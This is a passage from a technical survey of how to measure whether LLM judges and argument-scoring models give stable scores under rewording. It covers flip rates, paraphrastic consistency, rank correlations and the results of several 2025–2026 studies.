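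Oesterheld's own objection is that dividing by the spread rewards a judge for increasing its variance, even in ways that don't make consistency harder, such as giving scores of 0 and 1 very often. For example, a judge that gives 1 to every argument containing a number and 0 to all the others could get an excellent ratio without assessing any arguments. If half the arguments contain a number, the spread is as large as possible, and the scores rarely change because most rewordings keep the numbers.

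The ratio also depends on the dataset. If the arguments are all about equally good, even an excellent judge will have a small spread of scores and a poor ratio. So the ratio works for comparing judges on the same arguments, but not for comparing results from different datasets.

Libert and colleagues instead normalise by the largest variance that five rates could have, so an agent that always does the same thing gets a perfect stability score. They detect such agents with a separate test, in which extra information makes one option clearly right. Acting is right in only half of these cases, so an agent that never changes its behaviour does no better than chance. Their overall score multiplies the test results, which gives this agent zero. Adding a test like this is arguably safer than relying on a ratio, because it directly checks whether the agent responds to changes that should matter.

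### Counting changed verdicts

People who use a claim-verification system may only care whether a rewording changes the verdict. If the cut-off for "true" is two thirds, a drop in claim strength from 0.90 to 0.70 leaves the verdict unchanged, but a drop from 0.68 to 0.65 changes it from "true" to "uncertain". A count of changed verdicts would include only the second drop, even though the first is much larger.

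Pinneri and Louizos counted such flips separately for different ranges of the original score. For the 8-billion-parameter guard model LLaMA Guard 3, 83 percent of the verdicts in the ambiguous middle range flipped under paraphrasing, compared with 0.25 percent of the confident "safe" verdicts. But half of the confident "unsafe" verdicts also flipped, so small score changes near the cut-off do not explain all the flips.

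Researchers define flips in different ways, so the same answers can give very different results. Suppose a model answers "true" to the original text and "true", "true" and "false" to three rewordings. The mismatch rate that Faghih and colleagues use compares the original answer with the majority answer to the rewordings, so it counts no flip here. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a flip if any rewording changes the answer, so it would count one. If one instead compares the answers to the rewordings with each other, two of the three pairs disagree.

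The *PSF-Med* definition suits a setting where a single contradiction could be dangerous, but its flip rate grows with the number of rewordings. If each rewording independently had a 5 percent chance of changing the answer, the chance of at least one flip would be 14 percent with three rewordings and 40 percent with ten. This may not matter much within one study. On 500 questions in *PSF-Med*, the flip rate had a 0.94 correlation with the share of pairs that disagreed, and the models ranked in the same order on both measures.

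A flip rate doesn't show whether the model was right before or after the change, so Faghih and colleagues also measure how often correct answers become wrong and wrong answers become correct. Stability and accuracy can differ widely. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical model that flipped on 74 percent of its predictions but was still 78.7 percent accurate. *RoParQ* (2025) uses only accuracy. It converts the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrases to a logarithmic scale, on which each additional point means half the standard deviation.

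### Paraphrastic consistency

Srikanth and colleagues connect flips to accuracy mathematically. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency or $P_C$, is the probability that a model's answers to two wordings of the same problem are either both right or both wrong. Let $\theta$ be the share of wordings in a paraphrase group that the model answers correctly. Two randomly chosen wordings are both right with probability $\theta^2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. Averaging over groups gives

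$$P_C = E[\theta^2] + E[(1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2\,E[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the variance within the group. So $P_C$ is based on within-group variance, like the inconsistency of plausibility scores, but it uses correctness instead of plausibility.

The total variance in correctness has two parts:

$$\text{Var(correctness)} = E[\theta(1-\theta)] + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

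The variance in whether a model answers correctly has two parts. One comes from wording, and the other comes from some problems being harder than others. Dividing the wording part by the total, which is $A(1-A)$ for a model with accuracy $A$, gives the share due to wording.

Two models that are both 80 percent accurate can differ in how much their answers depend on wording. If one gets every wording right in 80 percent of the groups and every wording wrong in the rest, its $P_C$ is 1, and none of its variance is due to wording. If the other gets four out of five wordings right in every group, its $P_C$ is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$, and all of its variance is due to wording.

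A model with 80 percent accuracy must have a $P_C$ of at least 0.68. At 95 percent accuracy the minimum is about 0.905, so a $P_C$ of 0.91 is nearly the worst possible result for such a model, though it would be very good for a model that guesses.

To measure $P_C$, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, a dataset of 1,000 reasoning problems with 7,782 human-written paraphrases. A quarter of the problems ask which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. In one, George decides to buy a TV, and the TV turns out just as he had hoped. The model has to choose whether the screen was cracked or the installation went smoothly. The other problems are strengthen-or-weaken problems, like the one about the man at the grocery checkout.

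They chose problems that varied in difficulty and in how confident an existing model was on them, then reweighted the results to match the original test sets. The table below shows some of the reweighted results for one group of strengthen-or-weaken problems. The last column is calculated from the other two using the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy | $P_C$ | Share of variance due to wording |
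|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% |

The bag-of-words model uses only which words and short phrases occur. In the last column, it is about as sensitive to wording as RoBERTa, which is far more accurate. GPT-3 Curie does best in that column, but its accuracy is barely above chance. On the problems about explanations, the bag-of-words model and another simple model had a perfect $P_C$ but near-chance accuracy, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time, like the constant scorer. $P_C$ is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

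These models are many generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but some findings are relevant to training. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens of general text, and found that both accuracy and $P_C$ rose with the amount of text. Most of the gain in consistency came in the first 100 million tokens.

Fine-tuning on the task itself had the opposite effect on $P_C$. With 5 percent or less of the training examples, the models gave the same answer to everything, so they were highly consistent. With more examples, they became more accurate but less consistent, because they started to make finer distinctions. A fall in consistency can be a sign that a model has begun to learn the task. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that adding paraphrases to the training data might change this pattern, but they didn't test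 it.

They also ran RoBERTa on 7,295 model-written paraphrases. Its $P_C$ was higher on these than on the human-written ones in three of the four datasets. So a test that uses only model-written paraphrases, like the one Freedman and colleagues use for their scores, may make a scorer look more stable than it would be on people's more varied wording.

$P_C$ can't be applied directly to plausibility scores, because it requires a correct answer for each text, and Freedman and colleagues don't assume that an argument has one correct base score. It could be applied to their final verdicts, which do have correct labels, but $P_C$ was designed for two possible verdicts and they use three. If a claim is true and a rewording changes the verdict from "false" to "uncertain", $P_C$ would count the two verdicts as consistent because both are wrong.

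The table below compares the main measures.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group variance | Any change in score, with extra weight on large ones | Whether the change is due to chance, and whether the model just uses a narrow range |
| Corrected squared difference | Changes in the average score beyond what chance would produce | Whether the model just uses a narrow range |
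| Squared difference divided by spread | Changes that are large compared with the differences between arguments | Judges that give extreme scores for superficial reasons |
| Flip rate | Changed verdicts | Changes that don't cross a cut-off, and whether the verdicts are right |
| $P_C$ | Changes between right and wrong answers | Consistent errors, and changes from one wrong verdict to another |

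## Measuring whether stronger arguments score higher

A model can give every wording of an argument the same score and still score weak arguments above strong ones. To detect this, researchers need arguments whose order of strength they know or have good reason to assume. They can then measure rank agreement, which is how well the order of the model's scores matches this reference order.

Suppose the reference order of four arguments is A, B, C, D, from strongest to weakest. Spearman's correlation, the measure that Freedman and colleagues use, depends on how far each argument is from its proper place. If argument $i$ is $d_i$ places off and there are no ties among the $n$ arguments,

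$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For four arguments, the denominator is 60, so the formula becomes $1 - \sum_i d_i^2/10$. If the model swaps B and C, each is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the result is 0.8.

Kendall's correlation counts pairs instead:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four arguments form six pairs. Swapping B and C puts one pair in the wrong order, so the result is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

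| Order of the model's scores | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| B, A, D, C | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| D, B, C, A | −0.8 | −0.67 |
| D, C, B, A | −1 | −1 |

The orders B, A, D, C and B, C, A, D each have two pairs wrong, so Kendall's measure is the same for both. Spearman's is lower for B, C, A, D because it squares each argument's error in rank, which gives extra weight to the two-place drop of A, the strongest argument.

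Freedman and colleagues tested their models on 149 lists of four arguments, and the best result was a Spearman correlation of 0.944. If this is an average over the lists, it could reflect many small errors or a few large ones. A model would get this average if it swapped two neighbouring arguments in 28 percent of the lists (about 42) and ordered the rest perfectly, because each swap lowers a list's correlation by 0.2 and $0.28 \times 0.2 = 0.056$. It would get about the same average if it completely reversed four lists and made no other mistakes.

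A single list shows very little, because a model that guesses will score 0.8 or better on one list in six (4 of the 24 possible orders). Over 149 lists, its average would usually be within 0.1 of zero.

### Ties

Models that write out their scores as whole percentages often give two arguments the same number. The usual solution is to give tied arguments the average of the places they share. If a model scores A and B at 85, C at 70 and D at 40, then A and B both get place 1.5. The formula above is not exact when there are ties, so the ordinary correlation between the two lists of places is used instead. In this example it is about 0.95.

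This slightly favors models with coarser scores. A model with finer scores that was equally unable to distinguish A from B would order them correctly half the time, for an average of 0.9. The simplest version of Kendall's measure avoids this by counting a tied pair as neither right nor wrong. The tied scores then get 5/6, or 0.83, the same as the average for guessing the order of A and B.

If all four scores are the same, Spearman's correlation is undefined (0/0). Researchers then have to count the correlation as zero or leave the list out, and leaving it out would hide the model's failure to tell the arguments apart. This choice affects the comparison between models in the central experiment, because the prompted model can easily produce ties, whereas the trained regression layers almost never will.

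### Weighting errors by their size

With either measure, swapping two nearly equal arguments costs as much as swapping a good argument with the terrible one next to it. Cooper and colleagues use a different measure for their dataset of critiques, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be an expert's overall ratings of two critiques of the same position, with $r_i > r_j$. The model's loss on this pair is

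$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the model rates } i \text{ higher} \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if the model rates them equally} \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if the model rates } j \text{ higher} \end{cases}$$

If the expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the model's loss is 0.02 for scoring the lower-rated one higher and 0.01 for scoring them equally. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the main rater gave the mistaken critique 0.00 overall and the correct one 1.00, so scoring the mistaken one higher gives a loss of 1.00, fifty times as large. Weighting errors this way is sensible because a gap of 0.02 may just be noise in the expert's ratings. The weighted pairwise ranking error is the average loss over all pairs of critiques of a position, averaged again over positions.

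Only the order of the model's scores matters here, because the weights come from the expert, so squeezing the scores into a narrower range doesn't change the result. This is an advantage over the squared difference between the model's and the expert's ratings, which favours scores near the middle of the range. Suppose all expert ratings are 0 or 1 and a model is right about which 80 percent of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 and 1, but only 0.16 if it answers 0.17 and 0.83. When Cooper and colleagues tried squared error in 2025, only a few leading models did better than giving every critique the average rating.

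A ranking measure can't show whether a score of 0.9 means what an expert would mean by 0.9. A claim-verification system with fixed cut-offs depends on the scores themselves, so a good ranking isn't enough.

In 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest weighted error on LMCA, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Qwen3-8B, the model that Freedman and colleagues used in their main experiments, had an error of 0.164, which is not clearly better than random given the margin of error of 0.023. Yet the same model, when prompted for percentages, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.878 on the lists of four arguments. The two tests differ in many ways. LMCA is largely about philosophy and AI safety, its texts are often much longer, and Cooper and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model. Still, the gap suggests that rank agreement depends as much on the test as on the model.

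### Where the reference order comes from

The cheapest method is to have a model write arguments in order of strength. Freedman and colleagues did this with GPT-5 and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter the lists. The filter required Claude to identify the correct order twice, which random guessing would do once in 576 attempts, so Claude was clearly responding to real differences between the arguments. But these could be differences in length, vagueness or tone that go along with strength. A model asked for a weak argument will probably write an obviously weak one, and the filter then discards lists with arguments of similar strength, where a scorer is most likely to fail.

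**Expert ratings.** LMCA relies on people instead. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- centrality: how much the position depends on the claims under attack;
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what it says is true;
- clarity: how precise its meaning is;
- dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing;
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection;
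- overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength are hard to separate. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it lacks some property, but the property is unimportant. One could call this a weak attack on a central claim or a successful attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues multiply the centrality and strength ratings when they score models, because the product should be about the same either way.

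To see how well experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques independently, and two others rate some of them. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The paper measures the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the gaps on each criterion. The raters' average distance from the final consensus ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's was 0.169. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because each human rater's own final ratings are part of the consensus.

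Most large disagreements arose because the experts had read the texts differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. One that remained was over a proposal to force every district to match the country's ethnic proportions, and a critique saying that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The ratings differed partly because the experts disagreed about whether someone proposing this would already have taken the objection into account.

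The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and more than half have only one rating, so the reference order is largely one expert's opinion.

The public leaderboard's main score has also changed. According to the research group Epoch AI, it is now the ordinary correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues expect even the best possible judge to score only about 85, because human ratings are noisy. A correlation of 0.85 would mean that about 28 percent of the variance in the experts' average ratings is noise ($1 - 0.85^2$), assuming that the noise is unrelated to quality. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 85, but Cooper and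 colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach it in about a year.

A model could also do well on LMCA simply by preferring long texts in the researchers' own style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but it was often obvious. A model with this preference could also score very consistently, as long as the rewordings kept the length and style.

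General-purpose judge models may not rely much on length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 such models compare pairs of chatbot replies and found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict. But a model trained on LMCA could learn to use length, because it would often help in this dataset.

**Crowd comparisons.** Many people find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to put a number on either. Ocampo and colleagues tested their models against an existing collection of such comparisons, Webis-ArgQuality-20, which covers 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. The Bradley-Terry model, which they used to get scores from comparisons, gives each argument a positive strength $\gamma$ and assumes that

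$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75 percent of comparisons. A program searches for the strengths that make the actual results most likely. These strengths also predict results for pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C just as often, their strengths are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, so A should beat C 90 percent of the time. Ocampo and colleagues treat a tie as one win for each side.

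The model assumes that all the arguments lie on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, it can only give all three the same estimated strength. These estimates are also rough when each argument appears in few comparisons, and here each appears in only about 22.

A more serious weakness of the crowd data is that only one person judged each pair. Nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed, so there is no ceiling like the one for LMCA. The researchers screened workers by their approval rate on earlier jobs, but workers whose earlier work was accepted may still be poor judges of arguments.

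### How 12 models ranked the crowd's arguments

Ocampo and colleagues gave the 13,952 pairs to 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters. They asked separately about logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, and tried three kinds of prompt. Llama-70B with a few worked examples did best, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.477 with the crowd's ranking and a Kendall correlation of 0.327. Qwen2.5-72B without examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.466.

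Llama-70B gave the same answer as the crowd for 52.9 percent of pairs, only six points more than the 46.9 percent it would get by always answering "A". Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate agreement. But their random baseline gets 0.286, when chance agreement should give about zero, so the 0.493 probably overstates the agreement.

It is hard to tell whether the modest correlations with the crowd come from flaws in the models' rankings or in the crowd's answers. The rankings by Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, far higher than either had with the crowd. This could be because both models rank arguments fairly well and the crowd's answers are noisy, or because the models share the same biases.

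The best model's results were also nearly identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality (0.479, 0.488 and 0.464). Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model might judge an argument's logic by how confidently it is worded. If so, rewording an argument could change its ranking for logical quality.

Larger models usually did better, but Mistral-22B's correlations were slightly below zero, worse than Mistral-7B's. Mistral-22B was also very unstable. Ocampo and colleagues report a 7.75 percent difference between runs, but this counts only pairs that got three different answers in three runs. For the same model and prompt, only 35 percent of pairs got the same answer every time.

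### Should arguments be scored alone or against each other?

Researchers can use comparisons to produce a model's scores as well as to build the reference order. In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for doing this in a claim-verification system similar to Freedman and colleagues'. They object that a judge scoring arguments in isolation may use the scale inconsistently, can't account for overlap between arguments and doesn't establish a clear order. They consider it easier to choose the better of two arguments.

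Their system has a judge model compare every supporting argument with every attacking argument, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into strengths $\theta$. It then blends these with the scores $\tau$ that the judge gave to the arguments individually:

$$\tau' = (1-\lambda)\,\tau + \lambda\,\theta$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the comparisons have no effect, as in ArgLLM, an earlier system by Freedman and others. Wadhwa and colleagues compared $\lambda = 0$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ on three sets of claims, with five models writing the arguments and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

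With one supporting and one attacking argument per claim, the blended scores gave more accurate verdicts in 14 of the 15 combinations, by about four percentage points on average. They also did better in 14 of the 15 with two arguments on each side. But when each argument had its own supporting and attacking argument, the blended scores did worse in all 15 combinations, by about nine points on average. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that comparisons make scores more reliable, but this seems true at most for shallow argument structures.

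Even there, the evidence for better ranking is indirect, because it consists of verdict accuracy, not rank agreement. With one argument on each side, the tournament is a single comparison between a reason to believe the claim and a reason to doubt it. A judge that can already classify the claim correctly from the claim alone could improve the verdict by favouring the argument on the correct side, without assessing the reasons.

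Comparisons have other disadvantages. An argument's score in *ART* depends on how many arguments are compared, because the strengths add up to 1 and so average 0.5 for two arguments but 0.25 for four. Judges may also favour the first or second text because of its position. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so real differences in quality should not affect how often each position wins overall. Both positions won almost equally often with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but one position won 69 percent of the time with Qwen3-8B.

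### How wording errors become ranking errors

Inconsistency can damage a ranking. Suppose a model's average score over all wordings is $\Delta$ higher for one argument than for another. Each wording also adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. If the model scores one wording of each argument, the difference between the scores has mean $\Delta$ and variance $s^2 + s^2$, or a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The order flips when this difference falls below zero, which has probability

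$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

Freedman and colleagues report an inconsistency of 0.013 for the prompted model, which corresponds to $s = 0.114$. If two arguments' average scores differ by 0.1, this model will put them in the wrong order about 27 percent of the time. The most consistent model they trained has an inconsistency of 0.005, so $s = 0.071$ and it will get the order wrong 16 percent of the time. If the average scores differ by 0.3, the two models will get the order wrong only about 3 percent and 0.1 percent of the time, respectively, so wording mostly matters for arguments of similar strength.

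This improvement depends on $\Delta$ staying the same. If training only narrows the range of scores, $\Delta$ and $s$ shrink by the same factor and the probability stays at 27 percent.

Averaging the prompted model's scores over three rewordings of each argument would also reduce swaps, without any training. It would divide $s$ by $\sqrt{3}$ and lower the probability of a swap to about 14 percent, slightly lower than the trained model's with a single wording. It would require producing the rewordings and computing three times as many scores.

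The errors may not be independent. If one person writes both arguments in the same style, the style might raise or lower both scores together, which would make swaps less likely. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the 27 percent would fall to about 19 percent.

The formula only covers swaps caused by wording. If the averages themselves are in the wrong order, greater consistency makes the model wrong more reliably. Here are two imaginary scorers, each rating three wordings of a strong argument and three of a weak one:

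| Scorer | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stable but misordered | 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 |
| Unstable but well ordered on average | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.55, 0.50 |

The stable scorer rates the weak argument higher for every combination of wordings. The unstable scorer gives the strong argument a higher average score (0.70 versus 0.60) and rates it higher in seven of the nine combinations.

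Some judge models give very repeatable scores but rank replies poorly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small judge models score 300 replies from an even smaller model, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the replies, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 percent. But their Spearman correlations with the average score from nine human raters were only 0.258 and 0.303. The humans agreed with each other almost perfectly, so noise in their scores can't explain the low correlations.

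In the study by Ocampo and colleagues, Olmo2-7B gave identical answers in all three runs for every pair, yet its ranking had about zero correlation with the crowd's. It chose the argument in position B too often. The identical answers are surprising because they were sampled randomly, and the software may have reused the same random seed. But a preference for one position would also persist through any rewording, because rewording an argument doesn't change its position.

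Tiwari and Ocampo and colleagues repeated the same texts without rewording them. Freedman and colleagues tested rewordings. One of their trained models had about half the prompted model's inconsistency (0.007) but much lower rank agreement (0.525 versus 0.878).

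## How stable existing models are under rewording, and whether better judges are more stable

Consistent scores don't guarantee a good ranking, but better judges might still tend to be more consistent. Oesterheld tested this on LMCA with the 398 lightly rewritten critiques, comparing inconsistency with weighted ranking error across 32 models, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The inconsistency measure was corrected for chance and divided by the spread.

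Models that ranked critiques worse were somewhat less consistent. The Pearson correlation between ranking error and consistency error was 0.38. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this far from zero would occur only about 3 percent of the time. This figure leaves out one outlier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance. Spearman's correlation hardly changes (0.36 without the outlier and 0.35 with it), because it treats an extreme value only as last place. There were exceptions to the trend, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model that was one of the most consistent.

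Oesterheld also tested whether prompts that make a model more consistent make it a better judge. Each setting used randomly chosen expert instructions, example ratings and temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The correlation between inconsistency and ranking error was 0.24 over 116 settings of GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 over 105 settings of Claude Haiku 3, which Anthropic retired before Oesterheld could collect more data. Temperature probably doesn't explain the GPT-5 Nano result, since it had no significant correlation with either inconsistency or ranking error.

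### What correlations this weak can show

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the correlations, assuming that both errors are roughly normally distributed.

| Test | Correlation | 95% range | Chance that the more consistent of two is the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 62% |
| 116 settings of GPT-5 Nano | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.40 | 58% |
| 105 settings of Haiku 3 | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.22 | 51% |

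Consistency is therefore a poor way to choose between two judges, though it could help when there are many. With a correlation of 0.24, the most consistent of 116 settings would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations better at ranking than a typical one. The two small models' results don't clearly conflict, because their ranges overlap.

The range for the 32 models is probably too narrow, because models from one company are often similar. In a different experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that treating such models as independent made standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times too small. A correction of that size would widen the range here to include zero.

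On the other hand, noise in the measurements can hide a stronger relationship. Nearly all the GPT-5 Nano settings had overlapping margins of error. If half the variance in each measure were noise, the true correlation would be 0.48 rather than the measured 0.24. More samples per setting would help show whether the relationship is stronger.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, whose group studies similar questions, objected that general capability probably confounds many of the results, because more capable models are also more consistent. Such models may both follow the rating guide better and be less distracted by wording. If so, making a weak model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it a better judge.

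This objection mainly applies to the comparison of 32 models, which Oesterheld presents as a test of whether generally more capable models are more consistent. It matters less for the GPT-5 Nano result, because the model stays the same, but a prompt with better examples could still improve ranking and consistency separately. We should also expect some correlation between the two because wording errors directly cause ranking errors. None of this shows what happens when training rewards consistency itself. Oesterheld describes picking the best of many random prompts as an extremely crude form of such training.

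### Paraphrased essays and replies

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Their software rewrites the text a judge has to score and checks whether the judge gives the expected score. One of their datasets, Persuade, consists of argumentative essays by school students, which the judges score from 1 to 6. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges decide whether chatbot replies are harmful or help with misuse, mostly by answering yes or no. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them.

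The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Identical text, repeated | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 71.7% |
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 57.5% |

These figures measure agreement with an expected score, so a judge that gives the same wrong score every time gets zero. On Persuade, agreement was much higher for paraphrases than for repeats, but this doesn't show that the judges were more stable when the wording changed. The size of the errors also matters, and by that measure the judges did better on repeats. Their average distance from the expected score on Persuade was 0.95 points for paraphrases and 0.83 for repeats, which reverses the order in the table.

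Most tests also used only about ten items, so a single item can change a judge's result by ten percentage points. Dev and colleagues report the lowest paraphrase result, 40 percent, for Persuade in their text but for FORTRESS in their summary statistics. The FORTRESS results do suggest that paraphrasing can change a verdict, though a paraphrase that drops a dangerous detail could deserve a different one.

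Price did not predict reliability among the four models. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the cheapest, but it had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS and was within a point of the best on Persuade.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, checked whether models that do well on this kind of test are also better judges. They had 11 models judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, and scored each model's judgments against human labels. These scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10 with the models' pass rates on tests from Dev and colleagues' software.

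Their own tests, which an AI agent designs for each scoring criterion, had a correlation of 0.85. These tests include changes that should move the score in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to a neutral text should not lower its toxicity score. A judge's response to relevant changes may therefore be a better sign of its quality than its results on a fixed set of general tests.

This is only weak evidence against a link between stability and quality. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.7, which includes the 0.38 that Oesterheld found. The software also tests things other than paraphrasing, such as whether verdicts flip when they should.

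### Reworded instructions

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* keeps the judged text the same and rewords the judge's instructions. It tests five models on 33 dataset-task pairs, with five versions of each prompt, for 825 conditions in total. The models are GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. All ran at a temperature close to zero, so they nearly always chose the most probable token.

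The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. Five runs with the same prompt had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the results by task average 0.40, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Agreement across wordings was highest for judging whether an answer follows from the evidence (0.69) and poor for rating open-ended replies from 1 to 10 (0.28). Ten human annotators working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

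Random sampling can lower agreement as much as rewording does. When the researchers kept the prompt the same but raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

The changes in individual scores had little effect on the judges' overall agreement with people. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original wording's. But the judges' rankings of the models they evaluated sometimes changed a lot. When the judge ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to reading questions, the models' positions changed in 43 percent of comparisons between prompts. The positions never changed on one set of everyday dialogues. If the four models answered the reading questions about equally well, small changes in scores would be enough to reorder them.

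Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, including several models from 2026, and measured how much rewording the instructions lowered agreement, after subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. Agreement fell by an average of 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, but by only 6 points when they answered yes/no questions about facts and 3 to 5 points when they chose the better of two texts.

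Much of this difference comes from the number of possible answers. Reducing the coherence ratings to "high" and "low" cut the loss from 18 to 7 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were between neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4.

The newer models generally did well. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average stability among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks. On coherence, it lost 6 points and Kimi K3 lost 7, while the much older Llama 3 8B lost 33. But Llama 4 Scout, which is also newer than Llama 3, lost 33 too. Larger Qwen3 models weren't reliably more stable than smaller ones. On choosing the more relevant passage, the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points.

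These results offer some evidence that more accurate judges are also more stable. On three of the four tasks, the most accurate judge was also among the most stable. On the fourth, coherence, the most accurate judge was Claude Sonnet, whose loss from rewording was the median of the 19 usable results. But even Sonnet matched the experts' rating only 45 percent of the time on that task, compared with 35 percent for always answering "4".

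None of these judges is an OpenAI model, and Bellibatlu and colleagues dropped three flagship models because of their cost, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o and argues that newer models have the same problem, but it reports how well the two models agree with each other, not how well GPT-5.1's judgments stay the same when the prompt changes. Two perfectly stable models could disagree, so this isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 is unstable.

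### Reworded answers and their likelihoods

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, studied multiple-choice tests where the model's answer is the option with the highest likelihood. They trained two 1-billion-parameter English models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text translated into Spanish and back, so both saw nearly the same information in different words.

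The first model scored 2.3 percentage points higher than the second on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose how a passage continues. The researchers then used their method, ParaEval, which tries up to six wordings of each option and keeps the highest likelihood. This shrank the gap on ARC-Easy to 0.1 points and put the second model 1.3 points ahead on HellaSwag. Double translation may have lost some facts, but that probably doesn't explain the gaps, because trying more wordings of the answers closed them.

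They found a much larger effect when they replaced only the correct answer with its most likely paraphrase. Their detailed results show accuracy rising by about 8 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 14 for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, although their introduction gives a range of 5 to 8 points. Paraphrasing only the correct answer exaggerates the effect of wording, because only that answer is tried in several wordings and its likelihood can never go down. When they treated every option the same way, the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only slightly, from 72.3 to 70.5 percent.

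Length probably explains part of the effect too. The models preferred "Streak test" to the much longer "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". Each added token can only lower a summed likelihood, so short paraphrases have an advantage. Janeiro and colleagues saw similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so greater size doesn't remove the problem.

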